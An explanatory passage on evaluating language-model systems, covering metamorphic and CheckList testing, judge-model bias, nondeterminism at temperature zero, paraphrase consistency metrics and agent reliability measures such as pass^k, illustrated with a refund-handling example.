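Whether a relation holds can depend on the form of the output. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, gives the example of a system that labels sentences as positive, neutral or negative, where replacing a word with a synonym should not change the label. If the system returns a score instead, the relation is no longer safe to assume because, as Cho and colleagues note, changing "great" to "superb" may properly raise the score.

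### The three test types of CheckList

Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, brought metamorphic relations and ordinary tests together in a method called CheckList. It treats the model as a black box. Testers list the capabilities that a task requires, such as handling negation, and test each one in up to three ways:

- A minimum functionality test uses simple inputs with known answers. "I don't think, given my history with airplanes, that this is an amazing staff" is negative, but sentiment tools from Google and Amazon got every sentence of this kind wrong.
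- An invariance test makes a change that should not affect the output. Replacing one place name with another in a tweet to an airline changed the Google tool's answer in 20.8% of cases.
- A directional expectation test makes a change that should move the output in a known direction, or at least not in the opposite one. Adding a phrase such as "You are lame" should not make a tweet more positive. For the Google tool, it raised the score by more than 0.1 in 34.6% of cases.

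Ribeiro and colleagues ran these tests in late 2019, so the figures do not describe current products. But they show how a good score on a standard dataset can hide a specific weakness. The RoBERTa model was 94.8% accurate on one such dataset but got 30.2% of the negated sentences wrong.

CheckList produces test cases in bulk from templates. For the refund system, a template might be "I'd like a refund of {amount} for the {item} that arrived {number} days ago". Five amounts, ten items and eight delivery dates would give 400 requests, and a short program could work out the right decision for each.

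### The refund example

The four cases at the limits of the policy are minimum functionality tests. For the other two types, the tester can start from a request the system should approve: Emily Clark, a verified customer, asks for $80 on day 12.

The policy treats all customers alike, so a customer's name should not affect the decision. For an invariance test, the tester changes "Emily Clark" to "Fatima Khan" in both the message and the order record, and fails the system if it approves one request and denies the other. Rewording the message would be another invariance test, provided someone has checked that the meaning is the same. If the system is an agent, the tester could also vary its tools.

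The delivery date should affect the decision. For a directional test, the tester makes the date earlier, so that Emily Clark is asking on day 45. The system passes only if it approves the first request and denies the second. If the test checked only the second request, a system that denied everything would pass.

Now suppose the tester changes the name in the message but forgets the order record. This looks just as neutral as the first change of name. But if the shop verifies identity by comparing the two names, Fatima Khan is now asking for a refund on Emily Clark's order, and the system should deny it. A tester who still expects the same decision will count the correct denial as a failure:

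| System | Name changed in both places | Delivery date moved | Name changed in the message only, same decision wrongly expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the policy | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Never checks identity | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Approves everything | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Denies everything | Pass | Fail | Pass |

The system that follows the policy passes two of the three tests, while the one that never checks identity passes all three. More test cases of the same kind would not help, because the mistake is in the relation. If the tester corrects the third test to expect a denial after the change, the first system passes it and the second fails. Someone who knows the policy should therefore decide the correct outcomes for a sample of the altered requests by hand before the tester runs any system on them.

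### How many failures are real

Cho and colleagues measured how often such mistakes happen. They applied 36 relations to GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B and Hermes 2 in four tasks, such as answering questions about a passage and judging sentiment. Across about 560,000 tests, the models violated the relations 18% of the time on average. Rates for individual relations ranged from 0% to 80%.

The three researchers then examined more than 900 violations by hand and found that 62% were real faults. The other 38% were mostly false alarms. If the same share held for all violations, the rate of real faults would be about 11% instead of 18%, but this is a rough estimate because they sampled equally from every combination of model, task and relation. Earlier studies of language software reported false-positive rates from 0% to 57%.

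The most common cause of false alarms was a faulty change to the input. One misspelling turned "capital" into "apitpul", which made "What is the capital of Chile?" a different and harder question. Other false alarms came from comparing the outputs. Cho and colleagues used a small language model to score how similar two answers were, and it sometimes gave a low score to "unknown" and a longer answer that meant the same thing. Terragni remarks that the similarity score effectively becomes part of the oracle. A tester comparing refund systems can avoid this problem by having each system return "approve" or "deny" in a separate field, as long as every system can use that format.

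The share of false alarms was similar for all three models, so they probably did not distort the comparison much. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may well have lower failure rates. But a better model would not fix a misspelled question, so false alarms could make up a larger share of its violations.

Metamorphic tests also miss many errors. Cho and colleagues checked their results against the right answers for the source inputs. In about 27% of tests, the source answer was wrong but the outputs satisfied the relation. In about 10%, the source answer was wrong and the outputs violated the relation, so the relations flagged only about one in four of the wrong answers. A refund system that denied every request after day 20 would treat Emily Clark and Fatima Khan identically and pass the name test, so tests at the limits of the policy are still necessary. In another 11% of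 Cho and colleagues' tests, the outputs violated the relation although the source answer was right, so some of these violations may point to faults that checking against the labels alone would have missed.

Terragni recommends starting with five to ten relations specific to the system and rerunning them whenever the model or the prompt changes. A rise in the failure rate can then be informative even if every run includes some false alarms.

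### Testing models against their developers' rules

Writing tests by hand is manageable for a refund policy, but a developer's specification may contain dozens of rules. Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *SpecEval*, automated the work for three documents: OpenAI's Model Spec, Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, and the rules for Sparrow, a Google chatbot from 2022. They proceeded as follows:

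1. They divided the documents into 118 statements, such as an instruction to be "rationally optimistic".
2. For each statement, GPT-4.1 proposed situations that would test it, such as a student who has failed an exam and wants encouragement, and wrote prompts for them.
3. GPT-4.1 also answered the prompts and rated its own answers from 1 to 5. Over three rounds, it used the earlier ratings to choose new situations.
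4. They kept 20 prompts per statement, selected to elicit both compliant and non-compliant answers, and checked a small sample by hand.
5. Sixteen models from six developers answered the 2,360 prompts, and other language models, acting as judges, decided whether each answer complied.

A model's compliance score is the share of answers that the judge accepts. For a model *M*, a judge *J* and *N* prompts *x*, each written to test a statement *s*,

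compliance = (1/*N*) Σ *J*(*s*, *x*, *M*(*x*))

where *J* is 1 if the answer complies and 0 if it does not. The main results use the same model as candidate and judge, on the grounds that a developer's model should at least satisfy the developer's own rules by its own judgement. Anthropic scored 0.816, OpenAI 0.759 and Google 0.64.

Each model faced different rules and a different judge, so these figures do not rank the three companies fairly. Google's model also had to follow rules from 2022 for another chatbot. GPT-4.1's answers guided the search for prompts, so the test may be harder for it than for models that fail in other situations. The scores also do not estimate how often a model breaks the rules in everyday use, because the selection deliberately included prompts that had produced poor answers.

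As with the mismatched names, a test can penalise the right response, in this case because of how a rule is worded. OpenAI's rule on imminent harm requires the model to admit its lack of expertise and give only generic advice. One prompt described a friend lying unconscious beside a pool, with an ambulance on its way and nobody present who knew CPR. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4.1 all explained how to give CPR, and every judge marked the answers as non-compliant. Ahmed and colleagues concluded that the rule was badly written, since the answers served its purpose of preventing harm.

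### Bias in judge models

Style may also sway a judge model. Suppose the shop requires every refusal to explain its reason. One system writes, "Your lamp arrived 45 days ago and our limit is 30." Another writes three warm paragraphs under neat headings and never mentions the limit. A judge that favours long, polished answers might pass the second refusal and fail the first. If the judge comes from the same developer as one of the systems, it may also favour writing that resembles its own.

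Using several judges from different developers helps reveal such bias. Ahmed and colleagues compared three judges and found that Gemini 2.0 Flash was the most lenient and GPT-4.1 the strictest. Both gave their own answers slightly higher scores on their developer's specification. Most judges' scores were within 0.05 of the average, but two judges could differ by more than 0.09 on the same model and specification. This exceeds the 0.057 gap between Anthropic and OpenAI, so OpenAI's strict judge might account for some of that gap. Google came last even with the most lenient judge, so leniency can't explain its position.

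Testers can also compare the judges with people. Ahmed and colleagues asked three annotators to label 60 answers and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed rate of agreement and *p*ₑ is the rate expected by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The three pairs of annotators scored 0.23, 0.01 and −0.02. On average, the judges agreed with each annotator at least as well as the other annotators did, but this is a low standard because the annotators agreed so little with one another.

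Ahmed and colleagues attribute the low values to the large majority of compliant answers, which can have this effect. If two people each accept 54 of 60 answers, they will agree 82% of the time by chance, so even if they agree on 50 of the 60 (83%), kappa is only 0.07. But with so few violations in the sample, it is also hard to tell whether the judges can recognise one. A better sample of refund letters would include many that the judge rejected, and the annotators should first discuss a few examples to settle what the rule means.

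The tester can also hide each system's identity with little effort, by removing product names and phrases such as "As Claude, I…" and shuffling the answers before the judge sees them. A judge may still recognise a familiar style, so the tester can apply a metamorphic relation to the judge itself, by rewriting the plain refusal as three warm paragraphs that give the same reason and checking that the verdict stays the same. If the verdict often changes, the judge is scoring style, and the tester should revise the judge's instructions or have people judge those letters.

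## Measuring whether answers survive rewording and repetition

Suppose the refund system approves Emily Clark's request when she writes politely and denies it when she writes curtly. Her tone may have changed the decision, but the system might also have denied the polite request if the tester had sent it again. "Consistency" can mean giving the same answer when an input is repeated or when it is reworded. A tester has to measure the first kind before drawing conclusions about the second, because the answers to two wordings come from separate runs and could differ even if the wording had no effect.

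### Why replies vary at temperature zero

Even at temperature zero, when the software always picks the most probable token, identical requests can get different replies. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traces the variation to rounding errors combined with the way servers group requests.

Computers keep only a limited number of digits. With three digits, 1,230 + 23.4 comes to 1,250 instead of 1,253.4. As a result, the total of a long sum can depend on the order of the additions. In ordinary computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, because the first addition rounds away the 0.1, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1.

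To save time, a server changes the order in which it adds numbers depending on how many customers' requests are in the batch. The same request can therefore produce slightly different scores for the next token at busy and quiet times. If two tokens are almost tied, this difference decides which one is chosen, and the rest of the reply may change too. According to Thinking Machines Lab, parallel processors finishing in an unpredictable order play no part when a model generates text, although engineers often blame them. A server that received the same set of requests twice would return the same replies, but a customer has no control over the other requests in the batch.

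The lab asked an open model, Qwen3-235B, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, and got 80 different replies. All 1,000 began with the same 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the lab changed the software to add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 replies were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, the change increased the time for 1,000 requests from 26 to 42 seconds. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% for a similar mode in SGLang, a widely used serving program.

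An auditor can switch on such a mode when running an open model, but usually not when testing a supplier's endpoint. The auditor may not even be able to set the endpoint's temperature, since some reasoning models reject a setting of zero, according to *M-GATE* (2026). A deterministic mode also leaves the near-ties in place and settles them the same way each time, so customers will still see the variation if the shop's live system runs without it.

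Hidden text can also change between runs. *Dating the Model* (2026) points out that some systems insert the current date into the system prompt. This could change the right answer to a refund request, because a request made 30 days after delivery becomes one made 31 days after if the tester reruns it the next day with the same delivery date.

### Measuring reruns first

The tester must first decide what counts as a different answer. In *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 wrote between 6 and 11 different versions of a program per experiment at temperature zero, and every version worked correctly. Similarly, two refund letters can differ in every sentence and still contain the same decision, so the tester should compare the decisions rather than the wording.

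Suppose the system approves a request with probability *p* when the wording is polite and *q* when it is curt. One run of each wording will disagree with probability *p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*). Two runs of the same wording will disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*) or 2*q*(1 − *q*), which averages *p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*). Subtracting this average leaves the effect of the wording:

[*p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*)] − [*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)] = (*p* − *q*)²

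If *p* is 0.9 and *q* is 0.6, two runs disagree 42% of the time when the wording differs and 33% of the time when it is the same. The excess is 9 percentage points, or 0.3². If the system instead approves a borderline request half the time in either wording, two runs disagree 50% of the time whether or not the wording changes, so the excess is zero. A tester who ran each wording once would have a 50% chance of getting different answers and wrongly attributing the difference to tone.

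One pair of runs gives a poor estimate of this background variation. *Exact on Paper* (2026) compared three restarts of the same server on roughly 3,400 questions. One pair of restarts differed on 0.74% of the questions and another on 1.83%, so the paper recommends at least three repeats.

Rewording a prompt usually changes a model's results much more than rerunning it. In *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* (2026), which tested how models call tools, rewording moved scores about 58 times as much as a rerun for Llama 3.1 8B and about 11 times as much for another model. The gap was smaller for a judge model in *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026). Its verdicts on outcomes agreed with those from two reruns at kappas of 0.95 and 0.91, but rewording its instructions lowered agreement to 0.68.

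Reruns within a few minutes may still miss some of the variation. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) queried chatbots twice a day and found shifts that lasted for days. Claude Opus 5, for instance, gave markedly more neutral answers on five days in the week before its successor came out. In *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026), the same model rejected 23, 26 and 29 of 30 impossible problems in three runs, but only 12 in a new round of testing. Spreading the reruns over a week or more would therefore be sensible. A shift that lasts for days may also mean the supplier has changed the system, which the auditor can check with the saved replies.

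### How the Maryland study tested rewording

Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, a study from the University of Maryland, measured how often models change their answers when the wording of a question changes and its meaning does not. They built the alternative wordings in four steps:

1. GPT-4.1 mini rewrote each question, following a hint such as "reorder the clauses" or a tone such as formal or casual.
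2. A filter removed rewrites that were too close to the original. It divided the number of shared words by the length of the shorter text, and kept only rewrites that scored below 0.8.
3. GPT-4.1 mini judged whether the two questions asked for exactly the same information.
4. A separate language model checked that each question implied the other, a relation called entailment, and the pipeline dropped any rewrite that scored below 0.75 in either direction.

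Five people then examined about 1,250 pairs of questions. Their judgements agreed with the pipeline's in 92% to 98% of cases, depending on the benchmark.

The study used random subsets of four benchmarks: SimpleQA (obscure facts), TruthfulQA (questions that invite popular misconceptions), GSM8K (school word problems) and MATH-500 (harder mathematics). The 13 models were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and six sizes of Qwen 3, from 0.6 to 32 billion weights. All are older than the leading models of 2026, and none is a state-space or diffusion model.

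Each answer gets a label. In mathematics it is "correct" or "incorrect", and on the two factual benchmarks it can also be "not attempted". The main metrics are:

- the mismatch rate, the share of questions for which the label on the original wording differs from the most common label across the wordings;
- the flip rate, the share of questions answered correctly in the original wording for which the most common label is not "correct" (there is also a reverse rate, for wrong answers that become right);
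- the share of conflicting sets, meaning questions whose wordings produce at least two different labels;
- accuracy on any wording and accuracy on all wordings.

If *c*ᵢⱼ is 1 when the model answers wording *j* of question *i* correctly and 0 otherwise, then for *N* questions

*A*ₐₙᵧ = (1/*N*) Σᵢ maxⱼ *c*ᵢⱼ and *A*ₐₗₗ = (1/*N*) Σᵢ minⱼ *c*ᵢⱼ

### Equal accuracy, different consistency

Suppose two refund systems each answer five requests in four wordings, the first of which is the original:

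| Request | System A, wordings 1 to 4 | System B, wordings 1 to 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ✓ ✓ ✓ ✓ | ✓ ✓ ✓ ✓ |
| 2 | ✓ ✓ ✓ ✓ | ✓ ✓ ✓ ✗ |
| 3 | ✓ ✓ ✓ ✓ | ✗ ✓ ✓ ✓ |
| 4 | ✗ ✗ ✗ ✗ | ✓ ✗ ✗ ✗ |
| 5 | ✗ ✗ ✗ ✗ | ✗ ✗ ✓ ✗ |

Both systems get 12 of the 20 decisions right. They also score the same on the original wordings alone, and on the majority decision for each request. The other metrics separate them:

| Metric | System A | System B |
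|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the original wording | 60% | 60% |
| Average accuracy across wordings | 60% | 60% |
| Accuracy of the majority decision | 60% | 60% |
| Mismatch rate | 0% | 40% |
| Flip rate | 0% | 33% |
| Conflicting sets | 0% | 80% |
| Correct on any wording | 60% | 100% |
| Correct on all wordings | 60% | 20% |

System B's mismatches are requests 3 and 4. Rewording changes its decision from wrong to right on request 3 and from right to wrong on request 4, so its accuracy stays the same.

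### What the study found

The real models showed a similar pattern. Average accuracy usually moved by 0 to 5 percentage points when the wording changed, and never by more than 7.3. But the mismatch rate reached 23%, and up to 47% of sets contained conflicting labels. Both maxima came from small Qwen 3 models. For GPT-4.1, the share of conflicting sets ranged from 8% on MATH-500 to 30% on SimpleQA.

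| Model and benchmark | Original accuracy | Average accuracy | Mismatch rate | Any wording | All wordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, SimpleQA | 38.3% | 37.4% | 13.9% | 49.2% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1, TruthfulQA | 76.3% | 73.7% | 9.1% | 85.7% | 58.5% |
| Qwen 3 1.7B, TruthfulQA | 16.9% | 18.3% | 23.1% | 37.4% | 7.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, SimpleQA | 0.4% | 0.5% | 1.8% | 1.5% | 0.1% |

The flip rates for Qwen 3 1.7B on TruthfulQA imply two kinds of mismatch. About 11% of questions switched between right and wrong answers, in equal numbers each way, and about 12% switched between a wrong answer and no answer. In a refund system, the second kind would mean switching between wrongly denying a request and passing it to a human, so an auditor would want the two kinds reported separately.

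Larger models were generally more consistent, and so were models that reasoned at length before answering. There were exceptions, such as Qwen 3 32B, whose mismatch rate on SimpleQA rose from 15.0% to 20.5% with reasoning.

Faulty paraphrases may account for some of the inconsistency. On GSM8K, people agreed with the pipeline on 92.4% of pairs, and each question had more than eight paraphrases on average. If the other 7.6% were all faulty and randomly distributed, about half of the questions would have at least one bad paraphrase, which could create a conflict. When Faghih and colleagues also required GPT-5 to approve each paraphrase, GPT-4.1's mismatch rate on GSM8K fell from 3.1% to 2.0%, while Llama 3 8B's hardly changed, from 13.7% to 13.1%. Bad paraphrases therefore probably matter most for strong models.

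The study also reports no reruns of the same wording. It used deterministic decoding so that any change would come from the wording, but the Feynman experiment shows that temperature zero does not guarantee this. If rerun noise was around 1% to 2%, as it was between the server restarts, it could explain much of GPT-4.1's 3.1% on GSM8K but little of its 13.9% on SimpleQA. This comparison is only a rough guide because the models and tasks were different.

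Faghih and colleagues interpret accuracy on any wording, where one correct answer is enough, as knowledge that the model has but doesn't always retrieve. This is plausible for a question with thousands of possible answers, but it makes no sense for refund decisions, where a system that tossed a coin would be right on at least one of four wordings 94% of the time. Accuracy on all wordings falls as a benchmark adds more of them, so scores based on different numbers of wordings are not comparable. A system with an independent 95% chance of success on each wording would get all four right 81% of the time, but all nine right only 63% of the time. The study also gives two conflicting sets of all-wordings figures for the mathematics benchmarks, such as 70.0% and 87.2% for GPT-4.1 on GSM8K, so only its results on factual questions are safe to use.

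### Newer models

*Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) tested five models in April 2026 by restating logic questions, for example by replacing "if A then B" with "if not B then not A". Overall consistency was 60.3% for GPT-5.4 mini, 86.6% for GPT-5.4, 86.9% for Claude Sonnet 4, 89.4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 96.9% for o4-mini. The newest model was not the most consistent. A model counts as consistent only if both its answers are correct, so the scores combine consistency with accuracy.

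*Hallucination-R1* (2026) trains a model to search for equivalent wordings that cause errors. Stronger models made fewer mistakes on a single paraphrase, but the search still found wordings they got wrong. Such a search shows how badly a system can fail, while ordinary paraphrases better show how often customers will see it fail.

*Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* provides some evidence on repetition for the models released in September 2026. GPT-6 Astra solved all 25 solvable problems in each of three runs, while GPT-6 Sol solved 24 at least once but only 16 every time. A benchmark that counted a problem as solved after a single success would give the two models almost the same score.

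### Other ways to measure consistency

Choi (2025), in *RoParQ*, measured the spread of accuracy across wordings. Each multiple-choice question has an original wording and two paraphrases, and the model answers each wording with the options in eight different orders. This gives three accuracies per question. The score, XParaCon, takes their standard deviation, averages it over *n* questions and puts it on a logarithmic scale:

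XParaCon = −log₂((1/*n*) Σᵢ SDᵢ)

A higher score means more consistency, and an increase of 1 means the average spread has halved. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 5.16 in mathematics, which is an average spread of about 3 percentage points, while Llama 3.1 8B scored 1.92, or about 26 points. But Choi kept only questions on which Llama 3.1 8B had been inconsistent, so that model was bound to score poorly. The formula also gives no finite score for a perfectly consistent system.

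Another approach leaves the question alone and changes what surrounds it. Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, put a neutral sentence in front of each question. One problem about visitors to Buckingham Palace, for example, began with a remark about tourists at an ancient castle. They collected 30 answers with added sentences and 30 without, and calculated

C3 = 1 − *D*

where *D* is a distance between the two sets of answers, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Their main version used the maximum mean discrepancy, as model equality testing does. Because it compares whole sets of answers, this design takes account of rerun noise, which a single run per wording would not.

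Wu and colleagues also checked whether consistent answers were more likely to be correct, using the probability that a correct answer has a higher consistency score than an incorrect one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance. On simple arithmetic problems, the probability was 0.92 for C3, 0.86 for agreement between reruns and 0.84 for agreement between paraphrases. On school statistics questions, it was only 0.60 for C3.

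For open-ended questions, which have no single right answer, a tester can measure how similar the replies are in meaning. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 replies to each of 100 such questions from each model, at a temperature of 1. They used another model to turn each reply into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then compared the lists. In 79% of cases the average similarity was above 0.8. Replies paired at random from the whole collection scored between 0.1 and 0.2, which helps in interpreting the scale. Most of those pairs answered different questions, though, so their scores don't show how much variety to expect among replies to the same question.

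### Consistent errors and useful variety

A model can score well on consistency while refusing to answer or answering wrongly. Qwen 2.5 7B had the lowest mismatch rate of all 13 models on SimpleQA because it declined to answer 97% of the questions. In Choi's mathematics test, Mistral 7B was right only 34% of the time but scored as more consistent than Llama 3.1 8B, which was right 74% of the time. Training Llama 3.1 8B to handle paraphrases made it more consistent on those questions, but its accuracy fell from 74% to 69%.

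Consistency therefore can't replace accuracy, though a consistent error is easier to find and correct. If a system denies every request made on day 30, an auditor can find the mistake with one test case and the supplier can correct the rule. A system that denies only some of these requests, depending on how the customer writes, treats people with the same claim differently and is harder to repair. Like other metamorphic tests, consistency tests also work when nobody knows the right answer.

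High accuracy also limits how inconsistent a system can be. If a system is 95% accurate on each of two wordings, it can be right on one and wrong on the other for at most 10% of requests. At 60% accuracy the limit is 80%, so a fair comparison between systems has to normalise agreement scores for accuracy.

Consistency may be a fault in creative work. The 25 models in *Artificial Hivemind* mostly compared time to a river when asked for a metaphor about it, and a user who wants ten ideas gains little from ten versions of the same one. A consistency requirement therefore has to state what should stay the same. In the refund case, the decision and the reason for it should not change, but the wording of the letter can.

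### What to report alongside accuracy

A benchmark that claims to measure consistency should give, next to average accuracy:

- how often reruns of the same wording disagree, with the number of reruns and the dates;
- how often different wordings disagree, and how far this exceeds the disagreement between reruns;
- the share of requests that the system gets right on every wording and the share that it gets wrong on every wording, with the number of wordings;
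- how the testers produced the wordings, and how many of a sample people rejected;
- what counts as a different answer, with refusals and handovers to a human counted separately.

For example, the supplier who claims 92% might report that its system was right on all five wordings of 84% of requests and wrong on all five wordings of 5%. It might also report that two wordings of the same request led to different decisions 5% of the time, and two runs of the same wording 1% of the time. The shop would then know that the system misapplies the policy to about one request in twenty however the customer words it, and that for another 11% the outcome can depend on the wording or on chance.

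## Measuring the consistency of agents

Suppose Emily Clark asks an agent for an $80 payment, and the agent looks up the order, verifies her identity, issues the payment, sends an email and closes the ticket. If a tester repeats the request ten times, the agent may pay her nine times and refuse once. It may verify her identity before looking up the order in some runs and afterwards in others. One run may cost 2 cents and another 20 because the agent searched the wrong database first. The outcome, path and cost can each vary, so each needs its own measure.

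Small differences build up over many steps, because each action affects what the agent sees next. If an agent has a 98% chance of getting each step right, independent of the other steps, it completes a five-step task 90% of the time and a 50-step task 36% of the time.

An agent's actions also change the records, so the tester has to restore them before every run. Otherwise the second run would start with Emily already paid, and the right decision would be different.

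### Success at least once or every time

Benchmarks summarise repeated runs in two opposite ways. The metric pass@*k* is the probability that at least one of *k* runs succeeds, and pass^*k* is the probability that all *k* succeed. If each run succeeds independently with probability *p*,

pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ and pass^*k* = *p*ᵏ

Two metrics describe how an agent performs over *k* attempts at the same task: pass@*k* is the probability that at least one attempt succeeds, and pass^*k* is the probability that all of them do. If an agent has an 80% success rate and its attempts are independent, pass@5 is 99.97% and pass^5 is 33%. Pass@*k* suits a programmer who can test five attempts and keep one that works, but a shop can't issue a refund five times and keep the correct one. According to *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), many papers give neither metric and report only the average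 success rate, often from a single run.

In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran each model 20 times on 507 business tasks, such as changing a booking or processing a refund, and checked the resulting database records. Qwen3.8-27B succeeded in 51.70% of runs. It solved 89.35% of the tasks at least once, but its score for succeeding all 20 times was 10.93%. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.50% of runs and scored 47.53% for succeeding all 20 times.

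If Claude Opus 5 had a 66.5% chance on every task, it would succeed 20 times in a row only 0.03% of the time. Its actual score is far higher because it solves some tasks almost every time and others rarely. A tester therefore has to calculate pass^*k* for each task and then average the results. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) points out that applying the formula to the overall success rate generally gives a different quantity.

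The tester doesn't know *p*, only that the agent succeeded in *c* of *n* runs. The standard estimate is the share of all possible groups of *k* runs in which every run succeeded:

pass^*k* ≈ (*c* choose *k*) / (*n* choose *k*)

This estimate is right on average but can be far off in a single test. *AgentWorld* (2026) gives the example of an agent that succeeds in 8 of 10 runs. For *k* = 8 the estimate is 1/45, or 2.2%, which *AgentWorld* presents as the chance that eight users in a row have a good experience. But if the agent's true success rate is 80%, that chance is 17%. Ten successes would have given an estimate of 100%, nine would have given 20%, and seven or fewer would have given zero. The estimate averages 17% only over many tests. Choosing a *k* well below the number of runs is safer.

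A simpler estimate raises the observed success rate to the power *k*. Milletarì and Kundu show that this estimate is too high on average. Li and colleagues used it for their all-20 scores, so a task that a model solved 19 times out of 20 contributes 0.36 instead of zero. The share of tasks that a model solved in all 20 runs is therefore equal to or lower than the published score.

Both formulas in terms of *p* also assume that the runs are independent, and *ReliabilityBench* (2026) warns that they often aren't. If the shop's payment service is down for an hour, every run in that hour may fail. This is another reason to spread the runs over several days.

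Sorting the tasks can be more useful than either percentage. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) divides them into those an agent solves in every run, in some runs and in none. A shop could give the tasks its agent never solves to its staff. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on multi-stage analytical work, found such a group. On one category of decisions, 11 of 13 agents did not solve a single task in all three attempts, and the same failures kept recurring. On another category, GPT-6 Astra's pass^3 equalled its pass@3, so it solved each task either three times or not at all.

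### The twelve measures in the Princeton study

The most detailed attempt to measure all of this comes from Princeton University. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, looked at how industries such as aviation and nuclear power define reliability, and found four recurring dimensions. They turned these into twelve measures, each running from 0 to 1, with 1 the best:

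| Dimension | Measure | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Do repeated runs of a task all succeed or all fail? |
| Consistency | Choice of actions | Do the runs contain the same types of action in the same proportions? |
| Consistency | Order of actions | Do the actions come in the same order? |
| Consistency | Resources | Do the runs take similar amounts of money and time? |
| Robustness | Faults | Does accuracy hold up when tools fail? |
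| Robustness | Environment | Does it hold up when data and tool formats change? |
| Robustness | Prompts | Does it hold up when the instructions are reworded? |
| Predictability | Calibration | Does an agent that is 80% confident succeed 80% of the time? |
| Predictability | Discrimination | Is the agent more confident on tasks it gets right? |
| Predictability | Brier score | How close is its confidence to the outcome, counted as 1 or 0? |
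| Safety | Compliance | On what share of tasks does it break no rules? |
| Safety | Harm | How mild are the violations that do occur? |

The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately because an average could hide a rare but catastrophic failure. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) uses similar measures without combining them, and calls for testers to set a minimum result for each before the runs begin. That seems better for a refund agent too, since an average could let steady costs offset inconsistent decisions.

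### Formulas for outcome, path and cost

Let *p̂*ₜ be the share of runs in which the agent succeeds on task *t*. For *T* tasks, outcome consistency is

*C*ₒᵤₜ = (1/*T*) Σₜ (2*p̂*ₜ − 1)²

A task scores 1 if every run succeeds or every run fails, 0.36 if four runs in five succeed, and 0.04 if three in five do. An agent that fails every task every time gets a perfect score, as it should if the aim is to separate consistency from success. But the score doesn't fully separate them, because high accuracy limits inconsistency, as it does with reworded questions. An agent with an average success rate of 90% can't score below 0.64.

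The two measures of the path compare the runs of each task in pairs. Consider three runs by the refund agent:

| Run | Actions in order |
|---|---|
| A | Look up, verify, pay, email, close |
| B | Verify, look up, pay, email, close |
| C | Look up, pay, verify, email, close |

For the choice of actions, the tester calculates what share of a run each type of action makes up. The Jensen–Shannon divergence then measures how far two sets of shares, *p* and *q*, lie from their average, *m*:

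JSD(*p*, *q*) = ½ Σₐ *p*ₐ log₂(*p*ₐ/*m*ₐ) + ½ Σₐ *q*ₐ log₂(*q*ₐ/*m*ₐ)

The divergence between two runs is 0 if their shares of each action type are identical and 1 if they have no action type in common. The score is 1 minus the average divergence over all pairs of runs. Runs A, B and C contain the same five actions, so they score 1.

For the order of actions, the tester uses the Levenshtein distance, which is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one sequence into the other:

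*C*ₒᵣₔₑᵣ = 1 − average of [distance(*i*, *j*) / length of the longer run]

Runs B and C each differ from run A by two substitutions, so both score 1 − 2/5 = 0.6 against it. But run B differs only in a harmless swap, while in run C the agent pays before verifying the customer's identity. Since the order score is the same in both cases, the auditor also needs a direct test that verification comes before payment.

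These scores also depend on the scaffold, because it determines what counts as an action. An agent with one "process refund" tool that performs all five steps has no steps to reorder, so it would score 1.

For cost, the tester divides the standard deviation σ of each resource by its mean μ and averages the results over the set *R* of resources:

*C*ᵣₑₛ = exp(−(1/|*R*|) Σᵣ σᵣ/μᵣ)

If four runs cost 10 cents each and a fifth costs 60, the mean and the standard deviation are both 20 cents, and the score is exp(−1), or 0.37. Rabanser and colleagues include only successful runs, so that giving up early doesn't make an agent's costs look erratic.

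### Why few runs make an agent look consistent

Outcome consistency has a statistical bias that matters when comparing studies. Five tosses of a fair coin can't split evenly between heads and tails, and they often give four or five of one kind. An agent whose decisions are equally random will therefore look somewhat consistent by chance.

The size of the bias follows from the variance of an observed success rate, which is *p*(1 − *p*)/*K* for *K* independent runs. The average of a squared quantity is the square of its average plus its variance. Doubling *p̂* multiplies its variance by four, so

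E[(2*p̂* − 1)²] = (2*p* − 1)² + 4*p*(1 − *p*)/*K*

The last term is the bias. For a coin-flip agent the true score is 0, but the expected score is 1/*K*:

| Runs per task | Coin-flip agent (true score 0) | Agent with 80% success (true score 0.36) |
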